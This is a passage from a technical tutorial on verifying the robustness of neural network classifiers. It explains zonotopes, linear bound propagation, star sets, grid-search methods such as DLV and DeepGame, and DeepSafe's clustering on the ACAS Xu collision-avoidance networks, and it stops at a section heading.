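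Losing the relation between neurons also matters when the verifier compares scores. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a road-sign classifier whose "stop" score lies between 1 and 3 and whose "yield" score lies between 2 and 4. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier cannot determine which score is higher. But if the two scores rose and fell together, "yield" could be exactly 1 higher at every input. Marzari and colleagues weaken the property by treating both signs as one safety-critical group and proving that the label stays inside it, which would still rule out reading the sign as a speed limit. To prove the original property, the verifier needs a description that keeps the relation between neurons.

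### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps part of that relation by tracing different neurons back to shared sources of variation. It consists of a centre c and vectors g1, …, gq, called generators, and contains every point

c + β1·g1 + … + βq·gq, with each factor β between −1 and 1.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a q-dimensional cube. Every coordinate uses the same factors, so two neurons that depend on the factor β1 both change when it does. If x = β1, then x − x is β1 − β1, which is 0.

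For an affine layer, the verifier multiplies the centre and every generator by W and adds b to the centre. The result is exact. To find a neuron's lower and upper bounds, the verifier sums the absolute values of that neuron's entries in the generators, then subtracts the sum from the neuron's centre value and adds it to that value.

A stable ReLU also causes no error. For an unstable one, the verifier encloses the graph in a parallelogram. The top side is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, with slope λ = u/(u − l), and the bottom side is a parallel line through the origin. The vertical distance between them is μ = −ul/(u − l), so the new value is

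a = λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)·β,

with a new factor β for this neuron. The new factor is independent of the others because the rule knows only that the error lies somewhere in the parallelogram. The same scheme works for sigmoid and tanh, with a suitable slope and error range.

In the example network, x1 = β1 and x2 = β2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1:

a1 = (β1 + β2)/2 + 1/2 + β3/2,

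a2 = (β1 − β2)/2 + 1/2 + β4/2.

The sum is 1 + β1 + β3/2 + β4/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The zonotope improves the upper bound from 4 to 3 because β2 cancels, whereas the interval calculation counted x2 once for each neuron. The lower bound worsens from the correct value of 0 to −1 because the parallelogram includes negative values, which ReLU outputs can't take. Some tools therefore run several descriptions side by side and combine their bounds.

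Zonotopes take more computation than intervals. An image of 784 pixels starts with 784 generators if every pixel can change, and each unstable neuron adds another. The computation is still matrix multiplication, and it can handle large networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. On a network with 88,500 hidden units and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the paper reported a verification accuracy of 97% and an average time of 133 seconds.

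### Linear bounds substituted backwards

A zonotope has to bound the ReLU between parallel lines. CROWN and a closely related system, DeepPoly, instead keep one upper line and one lower line for each neuron, and these may have different slopes. DeepPoly also stores an interval for each neuron. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give its rules for affine layers, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*.

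To bound a score, the verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers, as in Wong and Kolter's calculation. For an upper bound on the score, it uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. When only the input x is left, the score is at most w·x + k for some vector w and constant k. Over a ball of radius ε around x0, the largest value of this expression is

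w·x0 + k + ε‖w‖.

The shape of the region determines which norm of w is used. It is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ ball, the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 ball, and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball.

Linear bounds preserve the relation between neurons because the verifier adds the coefficients from different neurons before taking absolute values. In the example, x2 has coefficient 1/2 through one neuron and −1/2 through the other, so it cancels. With intervals, the verifier takes absolute values first, so both terms count toward the bound. Linear bounds give a bound of 3 on the rival score, the same as the zonotope.

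The verifier can treat the margin in the same way. It subtracts the rival class's row of the last weight matrix from the correct class's row, which gives a network whose single output is the margin. If the score for "yield" is always 1 higher than the score for "stop", the part the two scores share can then cancel before the verifier computes any bounds.

One backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network once. However, the lines at each unstable neuron depend on that neuron's limits, which take a separate pass to compute. For m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for running the network once. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* reports computing bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

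For the lower line a ≥ αz, CROWN chooses α = 1 when u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. With this choice, CROWN proved robustness up to an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.00169 on a seven-layer network for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, compared with 0.00134 for Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel upper and lower lines. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image, compared with about 9 for Fast-Lin.

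### Tuning the slopes

A small area does not guarantee a good bound. Suppose the example network had a further layer, containing a neuron with input z3 = a1 − a2. To bound z3 from above, the verifier uses the upper line for a1 and the lower line for a2:

z3 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − α(x1 − x2) = (1/2 − α)·x1 + (1/2 + α)·x2 + 1.

For α = 1, CROWN's choice here, the largest value over the square is 3. For any α between 0 and 1/2, it is 2, the true maximum.

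Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find better slopes by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN:

1. The verifier starts with slopes from a quick rule such as CROWN's and computes a lower bound on the margin.
2. It computes how the bound would change with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that developers use in training.
3. It moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and returns any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end.
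4. It repeats the last two steps until the bound stops improving or time runs out.

A smaller upper bound on z3 is better, so here the steps reduce the bound instead of raising it. Between α = 1/2 and α = 1 the bound equals 1 + 2α, so the steps lower α until it reaches 1/2 and the bound reaches 2. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid. The upper bound on the rival score a1 + a2 stays at 3 whatever the value of α, because both coefficients are positive and the bound therefore doesn't use the lower lines.

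If the limits l and u of every neuron are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle linear program. Gradient ascent can find a tighter bound because the limits also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so tuning the slopes can improve the limits too. A linear program must treat the limits as fixed numbers, because making them variables would introduce products of variables.

For the extra neuron, α = 1 gives limits of −3 and 3 on the input z3, so the output a3 satisfies a3 ≤ (z3 + 3)/2. Backward substitution with the same slopes gives a3 ≤ 3. A linear program that includes the triangles of the first layer lowers the maximum of z3 to 2, but it still uses the line built from the old limits, so its bound on a3 is 2.5. Tuning the slopes tightens the limits to −2 and 2, so the line becomes a3 ≤ z3/2 + 1 and the bound is 2, which is exact.

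Ehlers could obtain a similar improvement by solving two linear programs for every neuron and rebuilding the triangles. Xu and colleagues report that the tuned passes are one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. In the case they plot, the tuned bound soon became tighter than the bound from the original linear program, and a new program built from the tuned limits gave a bound only slightly tighter than the tuned one.

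The method is still in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case splitting and optimises the intermediate and final bounds together by gradient ascent. Its library supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks.

### Star sets

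Unlike zonotopes and pairs of lines, star sets can express every linear relation between neurons. A star has a centre and a list of vectors, like a zonotope, but its factors can be constrained by any set of linear inequalities. A zonotope is therefore a star whose only inequalities keep each factor between −1 and 1. An affine layer multiplies the centre and vectors by W, adds b to the centre, and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

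*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact and an approximate rule for the ReLU. Under the exact rule, the verifier splits a star in two at each unstable neuron. It adds the inequality z ≥ 0 to one part and z < 0 to the other, where it also sets that neuron's coordinate to zero. In the example this produces four stars, one for each row of the table of cases. The largest rival score over all four is 2, so the exact rule proves robustness when the correct class scores 2.5.

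A network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, but it may produce far fewer in practice. When Tran and colleagues tested the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues, one network produced 421 stars for one set of inputs.

Each output star also shows which inputs produce it, because the inputs and outputs are expressed with the same factors. If some stars contain forbidden outputs, the verifier can add the condition defining those outputs to the stars' inequalities and recover every counterexample in the region. For one property that failed, 60 of the 421 stars contained forbidden outputs, and constructing the full set of counterexamples took about a second once the stars had been computed. If the correct class in the example scored 1.99, the counterexamples from the star with both neurons positive would be all its inputs with x1 ≥ 0.995.

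The exact star method was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, but it ran on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex could use only one. In a single-core test, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

The approximate rule keeps one star throughout. For each unstable neuron, it adds a factor for the output and the three inequalities of the triangle. The verifier then solves linear programs to find the limits of the neurons in the next layer, and these programs grow as the inequalities accumulate. At the last layer, the program contains the triangle of every unstable neuron, so it is essentially Ehlers's relaxation. Approximate stars therefore fall between propagation and whole-network linear programming. In the example, they give the same bound of 3.

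The extra inequalities made a large difference on the collision-avoidance networks. Tran and colleagues tried 17 queries for which exact methods had proved the property. Zonotopes proved it for 5, each in about a tenth of a second or less. A version of DeepPoly proved it for 6, and approximate stars proved it for 16, mostly in about six seconds each. The researchers had re-implemented both zonotopes and DeepPoly themselves. Their DeepPoly version also solved linear programs to find limits, which the backward method does not need, so its times are a poor guide to DeepPoly's own speed.

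### How error grows with depth

Part of the error comes from the set description alone, even in a network without any activation functions. Consider the affine layer

W = (1/√2)·[[1, 1], [1, −1]],

whose two outputs are (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2. Applying it twice returns the original input. The true set after an even number of layers is therefore the square it started from, with half-width 1.

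After one layer, the square has become a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. Intervals cannot describe a diamond, so interval propagation encloses it in an upright square with half-width √2. The second layer turns that square into a larger diamond, whose enclosing square has half-width 2. The half-width doubles every two layers and reaches 32 after ten. Zonotope propagation multiplies the generators by W at each layer and, after ten layers, recovers the original square exactly.

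For affine layers with weight matrices W1 to Wm, intervals compute the final half-widths as

|Wm| ⋯ |W1| r,

while zonotopes and backward linear bounds compute

|Wm ⋯ W1| r.

The second expression is never larger, because positive and negative weights can cancel before the verifier takes absolute values. The gap also widens with the number of neurons. Each layer of the same kind with 1,024 neurons, whose weights are all 1/32 or −1/32, multiplies the interval half-width by 32.

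| Description | Range of the example's rival score | Half-width after ten layers W |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 32 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with tuned slopes | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| Approximate star | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| Exact star | 0 to 2 | 1 |

With ReLUs between the layers, every description except the exact star also gains error at unstable neurons, and later weights can amplify it. The resulting wider limits loosen the next relaxation. For example, when the limits of neuron z3 go from −2 and 2 to −3 and 3, the maximum height of its triangle above the ReLU rises from 1 to 1.5.

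Tran and colleagues measured the largest change to every pixel for which each method could still guarantee the result on one image of a handwritten "1". On two networks with a single hidden layer, zonotopes, their version of DeepPoly and approximate stars all reached the same limit. On a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, the limits were 0.00248, 0.00255 and 0.00269 respectively, compared with 0.0036 for the exact method. The approximate methods' limits were therefore between a quarter and a third lower, in a network that is small by current standards. One image is weak evidence for a general estimate, and the exact method ran out of time on all the larger networks.

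### Carrying the output condition back to the input

Ordinary propagation treats all inputs in the region alike, including those that clearly keep the right label. Koller and colleagues use the shared factors of a zonotope to remove such inputs. After a forward pass, the verifier has the scores in terms of the input's factors and the error factors that the activation functions added. A counterexample must satisfy a condition on the scores, which the verifier rewrites as a condition on these factors. It then gives the error factors the values that make the condition easiest to satisfy. This leaves a linear inequality on the input's factors, and any input that violates it is provably safe.

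The example network shows how this works. A counterexample needs a rival score of at least 2.5, so

1 + β1 + β3/2 + β4/2 ≥ 2.5.

The two error factors can together contribute at most 1, so β1 must be at least 0.5. Since x1 = β1, the verifier can discard every input with x1 below 0.5 and run a second pass on the rest.

The second pass bounds the rival score at 2.4, so no counterexample exists and the network is robust. Ehlers's linear programs gave the same two numbers, 0.5 and 2.4, but here the verifier needed only matrix arithmetic and a bound on one inequality.

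After the cut, the computed scores cover only the remaining inputs. They are enough to show that no counterexample exists, but they do not give the range of scores over the original region.

If a forbidden output is still possible, the verifier uses the factors to look for a real counterexample. It sets each factor to the end of its range that pushes the scores furthest towards a violation, reads off the corresponding input, and runs the network on it. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this search found 647 counterexamples within 50 rounds. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that changes each input entry in the direction given by the network's gradient, found 257.

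One refinement is rarely enough for a larger network, so Koller and colleagues alternate refinement with splitting the region into subproblems. On the collision-avoidance networks, refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652, a reduction of 59.6%. On the sentence classifiers, the average fell by 65.3%, and the share of queries the tool settled rose from 80.8% to 89.2%. The subproblem averages count only queries the tool could settle both with and without refinement.

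On the collision-avoidance networks, the extra passes raised the longest time for one round from 119 to 303 milliseconds, but the longest time for a whole query fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. Because the method consists of matrix operations, it also runs faster on a GPU, where the verifier can process up to 1,024 subproblems at once. With refinement on in both cases, moving from a CPU to a laptop GPU reduced the longest time on these networks from 40.1 to 6.9 seconds.

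## Layer-by-layer search over a finite set of changes

Propagation covers infinitely many inputs at once by describing them as a set. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) uses "layer by layer" for a different method. Its tool, DLV, reduces the region to a finite set of points by allowing only changes of fixed sizes. It runs the network on each point and compares the labels. If the label never changes, DLV moves to the next layer and changes that layer's values, which can reach inputs that the earlier changes skipped.

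Each check is an ordinary run of the network, so it uses no relaxation and no error builds up with depth. But a proof must also cover the points between the steps.

### Regions, manipulations and ladders

DLV gives each layer a region, which is a set of values around those that the original input produces at that layer. The region at the input layer is the perturbation region, and the user assumes that a person would give every point in it the same label. For each later layer, mapping its region back to the previous layer must cover the previous layer's region.

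A manipulation is a single step within a layer that adds a fixed amount to some entries of the layer's vector, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. The start and end of the step are opposite corners of a box.

A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at the original values. Each later point is made by applying one manipulation to the point before it, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. Several manipulations may be available at each point, so the ladders form a tree. The network is safe under the manipulations if the tree includes every permitted step, the boxes cover the region, and the label never changes along any ladder.

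The boxes cover the region, but the search checks only their corners. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, where the original input is 0. The correct class always scores 0.4 and the rival scores

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The rival wins between 0.4 and 0.6. Steps of size 1 visit only −1, 0 and 1, where the rival scores 0, and miss the problem. Steps of 1/2 find it. Steps of 1/3 miss it again, because the rival scores only 1/3 at both x = 1/3 and x = 2/3. Smaller steps are therefore not always better.

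Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring minimal manipulations. A manipulation is minimal if it can't be split into two steps that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. The step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because it can be split at 1/2. The step from 0 to 1/2 is minimal because the label changes only once along it, so the change can be detected by checking the end point.

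Three theorems connect these definitions:

1. If the network gives one label throughout a layer's region, it is safe under any manipulations in that region. This follows because ladders visit only points of the region.
2. If the network is safe under manipulations that are all minimal, it gives one label throughout the region.
3. Suppose that every manipulation at one layer corresponds to a sequence of manipulations at the next layer. The later set is then a refinement of the earlier one, and safety under the later manipulations implies safety under the earlier ones.

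For earlier layers, the third theorem establishes only a statement about steps. To prove that every input in the region is safe, DLV needs minimal manipulations at some layer. The second theorem then implies that the whole region at that layer is safe, and because the regions fit together, so is the whole input region.

### A label change that the input grid misses

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. They trained it on 5,000 points, and it was more than 99% accurate.

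The test starts from the point (3.59, 1.11) and allows each coordinate to change by up to 1. With steps of size 1, the search visits the original point and its eight neighbours. All nine receive the same label, so the network is safe under these manipulations, although the square of allowed changes also contains points with the other label.

DLV then selects two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and allows their values to change by up to 3.6 and 3.52. When DLV maps the new points back to the input, they differ from the original nine, and one has the other label.

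The input-layer search thus wrongly returned "safe", an error that the minimality condition is meant to prevent. Searching a deeper layer corrected it here, but the points from a hidden layer are not guaranteed to land where the label changes. The experiment also tests the search more than the network, because the network was so accurate that the label change probably follows the true curve and is not a mistake.

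### Image classifiers

A full search is impossible for images, so DLV changes only some entries of a layer. It selects those whose values lie furthest from the layer's average, on the assumption that changing them is most likely to alter the label.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Entries selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | first hidden | up to 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | first hidden | up to 500 |
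| ImageNet photographs (VGG16 network) | 138,357,544 | second | up to 20,000 |

In each case, a selected entry could move up by 1, move down by 1 or stay the same, so even 150 entries have 3^150 combinations, about 4 × 10^71. DLV avoids checking them all by dividing the entries into groups of five, called features, and assuming that the features are independent. Each feature has 3^5 = 243 combinations, so 30 features have 7,290. Checking each feature separately can miss a label change that occurs only when two features change together.

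For most of the MNIST images, DLV found a label change after altering at most 100 entries, and for some after fewer than 30. With a limit of 40 entries, it could check every layer through to the output and report "safe" at each one. On CIFAR-10, finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes.

VGG16 was far larger than the networks complete verifiers could handle at the time. DLV changed VGG16's label for one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 entries of the second layer. It reported another street sign safe with 20,000 entries selected.

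The second layer has 3,211,264 entries, so the selection covers about 0.6% of them. Despite the "safe" result, the label could still change if any of the other 99.4% change, or if the selected entries change by an amount other than 1. DLV also produced these street-sign results with a single-path search, which works through the features in one fixed order instead of trying every order. Because the steps apply to the second layer's values, the result does not give a distance ε within which the photograph can safely change.

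A comparison on 500 MNIST images suggests how much the selection matters. The single-path search found adversarial examples for 52.3% of the images when it could change up to 75 entries of the first hidden layer, for 79% with 150 entries, and for 98% with 450. Nearly all the images that passed at 75 entries therefore failed at 450. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm, an attack that uses the network's derivatives to choose pixels, succeeded on up to 99%.

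### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues claim that DLV is guaranteed to find adversarial examples, if they exist, for the given region and family of manipulations. In their 2018 survey, they again say the framework is guaranteed to find a misclassification if there is one.

The theorems support this claim only for minimal manipulations, which the original paper acknowledges are impractical to compute. Checking whether a given set is minimal is also intractable for a large network. Refinement was meant to make up for this by shrinking the steps from layer to layer, but exact refinement produced steps so small that the search took too long, so DLV uses a weaker version. In this version, a manipulation from the earlier layer doesn't have to end exactly on a point that the later steps reach. It may end anywhere in the box between two consecutive points, as long as these are no further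 apart than a set tolerance. The tolerance was 0.1 in the test with the curve and 1.0 in the image experiments, where it was as large as the starting step.

In *DeepSafe*, which introduces a clustering method, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) object that DLV can rule out adversarial perturbations only at the discrete points it explores. Liu and colleagues specify that DLV is always complete but is sound only when its search tree is minimal. Their version of DLV builds the tree heuristically, so the tree may not be minimal.

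In principle, the search need not miss any images between its points. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a search that starts at the input and changes pixel values by one at a time can visit every image in the region. But even a small image has far too many variants for that. Huang and colleagues call such a search impractical and say that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features.

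The reply also does not apply to the image experiments in the table, which used steps of 1 in hidden layers. Stored images can produce only finitely many hidden-layer values, but these needn't be evenly spaced, and steps of 1 can skip many of them.

Exhaustive search works much better when a network has few inputs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five, so 100 values for each would give ten billion combinations. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, propose adding a layer to these networks that rounds each input to one of a fixed set of values. The rest of the network then receives only finitely many different inputs, and running it on all of them gives a complete proof. Because the system in use also rounds its inputs, no unrounded values are left unchecked. The method requires changing the controller, although earlier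 simulations had found that this kind of rounding gives acceptable accuracy.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea from single decisions to whole encounters, in which each decision affects the network's next input. It rounds the state of the encounter and works backwards from the unsafe states, which reduces the number of cases to check.

### Bounds on the safe radius

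*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same research group, adds a limit on what can happen between grid points. It calculates bounds on the maximum safe radius, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. For the example network, this is the critical distance of 1.25.

The limit comes from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The rival score in the example network has L = 2 under the ℓ∞ norm. A grid with spacing 1/3 on the square from −1 to 1 has 7 × 7 = 49 points. The smallest margin at these points is 0.5, and every input in the square is within 1/6 of one of them. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 2/6, or about 0.17, everywhere in the square, so running the network on the 49 points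 proves robustness without any analysis of the ReLUs.

The one-input network fails the same check. Its rival score has L = 1, so with steps of size 1, the score at a point can exceed its value at the nearest grid point by up to 0.5. The margin at x = 0 is only 0.4, so the grid search cannot rule out a change of class between grid points.

In general, let τ be the grid spacing and d the diagonal of a grid cell. For n inputs, d is τ under the ℓ∞ norm, √n·τ under ℓ2 and n·τ under ℓ1. The condition on each grid point is

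d/2 × (L of its own class + L of the rival) ≤ margin at that point,

for every rival. If all the grid points satisfy it, and r is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, then

r − d/2 ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ r.

For a 784-pixel image and τ = 0.1, the possible error d/2 is 1.4 under ℓ2.

This condition is hard to satisfy in a region that contains adversarial examples. Two classes tie at a decision boundary, and every boundary point lies within d/2 of some grid point. The margin at that grid point is at most what the condition requires, so the condition almost always fails there, no matter how fine the grid is. It can still hold in a smaller ball that contains no decision boundary, which gives a lower bound on the safe radius.

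Wu and colleagues organise the search as a game. One player chooses a feature, which here is a group of pixels, and the other changes a pixel within it. When both players try to reach an adversarial example by the shortest route, the value of the game is r. Their tool, DeepGame, approaches this value from both sides:

- For the upper bound, it plays many partly random games, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Every adversarial example it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one.
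- For the lower bound, it uses the A* search algorithm, which explores the most promising points first. To estimate the remaining distance to a label change, it divides the margin by the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. This never overestimates the distance, so the search can't overlook a nearer adversarial example on the grid.

The user can stop DeepGame at any time and keep both bounds. It needs only a valid Lipschitz constant and the ability to run the network, not access to its weights. A loose constant is easy to compute, but it requires a finer grid.

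The gap between the bounds can be wide. For one MNIST image of a "4", the upper bound under ℓ2 was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. For a fixed amount of computation, the gap grew as Wu and colleagues allowed more pixels to change. The size of the game grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a single round of the lower-bound search could take hours.

The search was more effective at finding adversarial examples. In a comparison on MNIST, a version of DeepGame without the lower bound changed 6.11 pixels on average and took about 4 seconds per image, while DLV changed 13.02 pixels and took about 181 seconds. This comparison tests DLV as an attack and gives little evidence about its proofs.

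The later method also drops the search through hidden layers. Huang's slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present the game as a way to verify a single layer. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) extends the game to videos, where the players alter the apparent motion between frames.

A related tool, DeepGO, uses the Lipschitz constant to choose its points instead of fixing a grid in advance. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) introduced it, and *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar procedure for finding a minimum. In the one-input network, the margin is 0.4 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The method draws a line from each of these points towards the other, falling with slope L = 1. The margin can't lie below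 either line, and the lines meet at x = 1/2 at a height of −0.1, so the margin is at least −0.1 everywhere between the two points. The method then runs the network at x = 1/2 and finds a margin of exactly −0.1, so this is the minimum and x = 1/2 is a counterexample. In general, the method repeats the step on the smaller intervals until the lower bound is close enough to the smallest margin found.

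The guarantee holds only if the slope is large enough. The 2023 paper estimates the slope by multiplying the steepest change found so far between neighbouring points by a factor greater than 1. In this example, the two end points have equal margins, so the estimate would be zero and the lower bound 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the network is robust. The paper argues that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, but this does not guarantee that it will do so when the search stops after finitely many steps.

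DeepGO's performance depends heavily on the number of inputs that can change but, according to the paper, not on the size of the network. The method nests a one-dimensional search for each input inside the search for the previous one, so if each search needed 20 points, five inputs would take 3.2 million runs of the network and ten would take about ten trillion.

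## Clustering: using labelled data to find regions to prove

Propagation, linear programming and grid search all start with a given region. Gopinath and colleagues' method, DeepSafe, chooses regions by finding groups of neighbouring inputs that share a label. It centres a ball on each group and passes the ball to an existing verifier.

### The case against checking single inputs

A robustness proof for a small ball around one test input applies only inside that ball. Checking more test inputs adds more balls, but does not show which regions between them should have a single label.

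A network can't be robust around every input, because its label has to change at each legitimate border between labels. Katz and colleagues had tried a less strict requirement, which limits how much the scores of nearby inputs may differ. This can hold across a border, but someone still has to find by hand the regions where it is likely to hold.

Gopinath and colleagues argue that labelled data can replace this manual search. If several hundred neighbouring inputs all have the same label, the points between them probably should too, and a label change there is more likely to be an error than one halfway between two classes. They compare the regions to the "likely invariants" of program analysis, properties that a tool guesses from observed runs of a program and then tries to prove. The clustering uses only the data, not the network's weights, so the same regions can be used for any network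 trained on the same task.

### Label-guided k-means

The grouping relies on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts from k random centres and assigns each input to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, called the centroid, and repeats both steps until no assignment changes. Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so DeepSafe adds a loop around it:

1. Collect every input with a known label, including the validation and test data.
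2. Run k-means with k equal to the number of labels.
3. If a cluster contains inputs with m different labels, run k-means again on that cluster alone, with k = m. Repeat until every cluster has one label.
4. For each cluster, compute the average distance r of its inputs from the centroid, and use r as the radius of the ball. The largest distance, R, would take in the sparse outer part of the cluster, which may border another class.
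5. Rank the clusters by density, defined as the number of inputs divided by r, and set aside the sparse ones.
6. For each wrong label, have the verifier search the ball for an input at which that label scores at least as high as the cluster's own.

Nine labelled points in the plane are enough to trace the procedure:

| Inputs | Label |
|---|---|
| (−7, 0), (−6, 0), (−5, 0) | A |
| (−1, 2.5), (0, 1.5), (1, 0.5) | A |
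| (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1) | B |

The example network now takes inputs from the whole plane. Class A always scores 2.5, and its rival, class B, scores a1 + a2. The network labels all nine points correctly.

There are two labels, so k-means first looks for two clusters. One contains the three points on the left, and the other contains the remaining six, whose mean is (2, 1.25). The middle three points end up with the B points because they lie closer to that mean than to (−6, 0). This second cluster has two labels, so DeepSafe splits it in two, which separates the middle points from those on the right. All three clusters now have a single label:

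| Cluster | Label | Centroid | Largest distance R | Average distance r | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | (−6, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Middle | A | (0, 1.5) | 1.41 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| Right | B | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 4.5 |

The verifier then checks each ball, with distance measured here in the ℓ1 norm. B scores 0 throughout the left ball and at least 6.67 throughout the right ball, so both are safe. B's highest score in the middle ball is 1.5 + 0.94 = 2.44, just below A's 2.5, so this ball is safe too.

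With the larger radius of 1.41, the middle ball would have failed because it would have included the point (0, 2.8), where B scores 2.8. It is unclear whether B is the wrong label there, since the nearest labelled point is 1.04 away.

### One query for each wrong label

For a cluster with centroid c and label A, and a wrong label B, the verifier searches for an input x such that

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score of B at x ≥ score of A at x.

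Gopinath and colleagues use "targeted robustness" to mean that the network cannot give a particular wrong label B anywhere in the ball. If the verifier proves this for every wrong label, the ball is a safe region.

Targeted robustness is useful when full robustness fails or takes too long to prove. In a network that reads traffic lights, mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable, but mistaking red for green is not. *Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a driver will react quickly, moderately or slowly. A targeted proof could guarantee that the network never labels a quick reaction as slow within a given distance.

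A failed query returns an input for which B's score is at least as high as A's. The network may still give that input a third label, if that label scores higher than both.

Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, a complete solver for ReLU networks, although any verifier would work. Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists, so DeepSafe starts with the wrong label that has the best score at the centroid. DeepSafe also gives Reluplex lower and upper bounds for every input, which make many neurons stable when the ball is small. The queries are independent, so several machines can run them at once.

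Grese and Pasareanu describe a variant in which the verifier searches for the largest radius around the centroid that it can prove safe, instead of using a radius fixed in advance. They call this the verified radius. For the middle cluster of the example, it is 1 under ℓ1. They suggest storing the resulting safe regions and using them as guards while the network is running. The system would check whether each new input lies in a proved region, as a measure of confidence in the prediction.

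### Results on a collision-avoidance network

The main test used one of the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network's five inputs are the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

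*DeepSafe* describes this network as having eight hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons each, or 2,400 in all. This is probably a slip, because Katz and colleagues counted 300 neurons in total in each network of this family. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also reports that Reluplex works only for networks with several hundred neurons.

The data consisted of 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering with the ℓ2 norm produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input, about 375 inputs each on average, and 146 clusters with a single input. A single-input cluster has a radius of zero, so it offers no region to prove. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

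| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| All wrong labels ruled out | 18 |
| Some wrong labels ruled out, no answer in time on the others | 9 |
| No answer in time on any label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The results in the 2017 preprint account for only 36 of the 40 clusters, and the preprint does not explain what happened to the other four. Further checks confirmed that the counterexamples were valid in four of the six clusters that had them, but those four are already included in the 36, so they are not the missing ones. The abstract of the 2018 conference version claims "many" safe regions for the two networks tested, without giving a number.

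The 40 clusters are about 0.6% of those with more than one input, and they are not a random sample. A shared label is most plausible in dense clusters, which are also where the network had the most training data. The share of safe clusters among these 40 is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the input space.

The six clusters with counterexamples needed further checking, because an input between known data points may be one the network was never meant to handle. The network's developers suggested that a valid counterexample should have the same relative heading and speeds of both aircraft as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore searched two slices of each cluster in which only the distance and the angle to the other aircraft could vary. The first slice fixed the heading and speeds at the centroid's values, and the second fixed them at their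 most common combination in the cluster.

In two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. In the other four, the search found valid counterexamples, including cases where the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right one, and the reverse. Experts on the system confirmed that these were errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

### How much of each ball the proof covers

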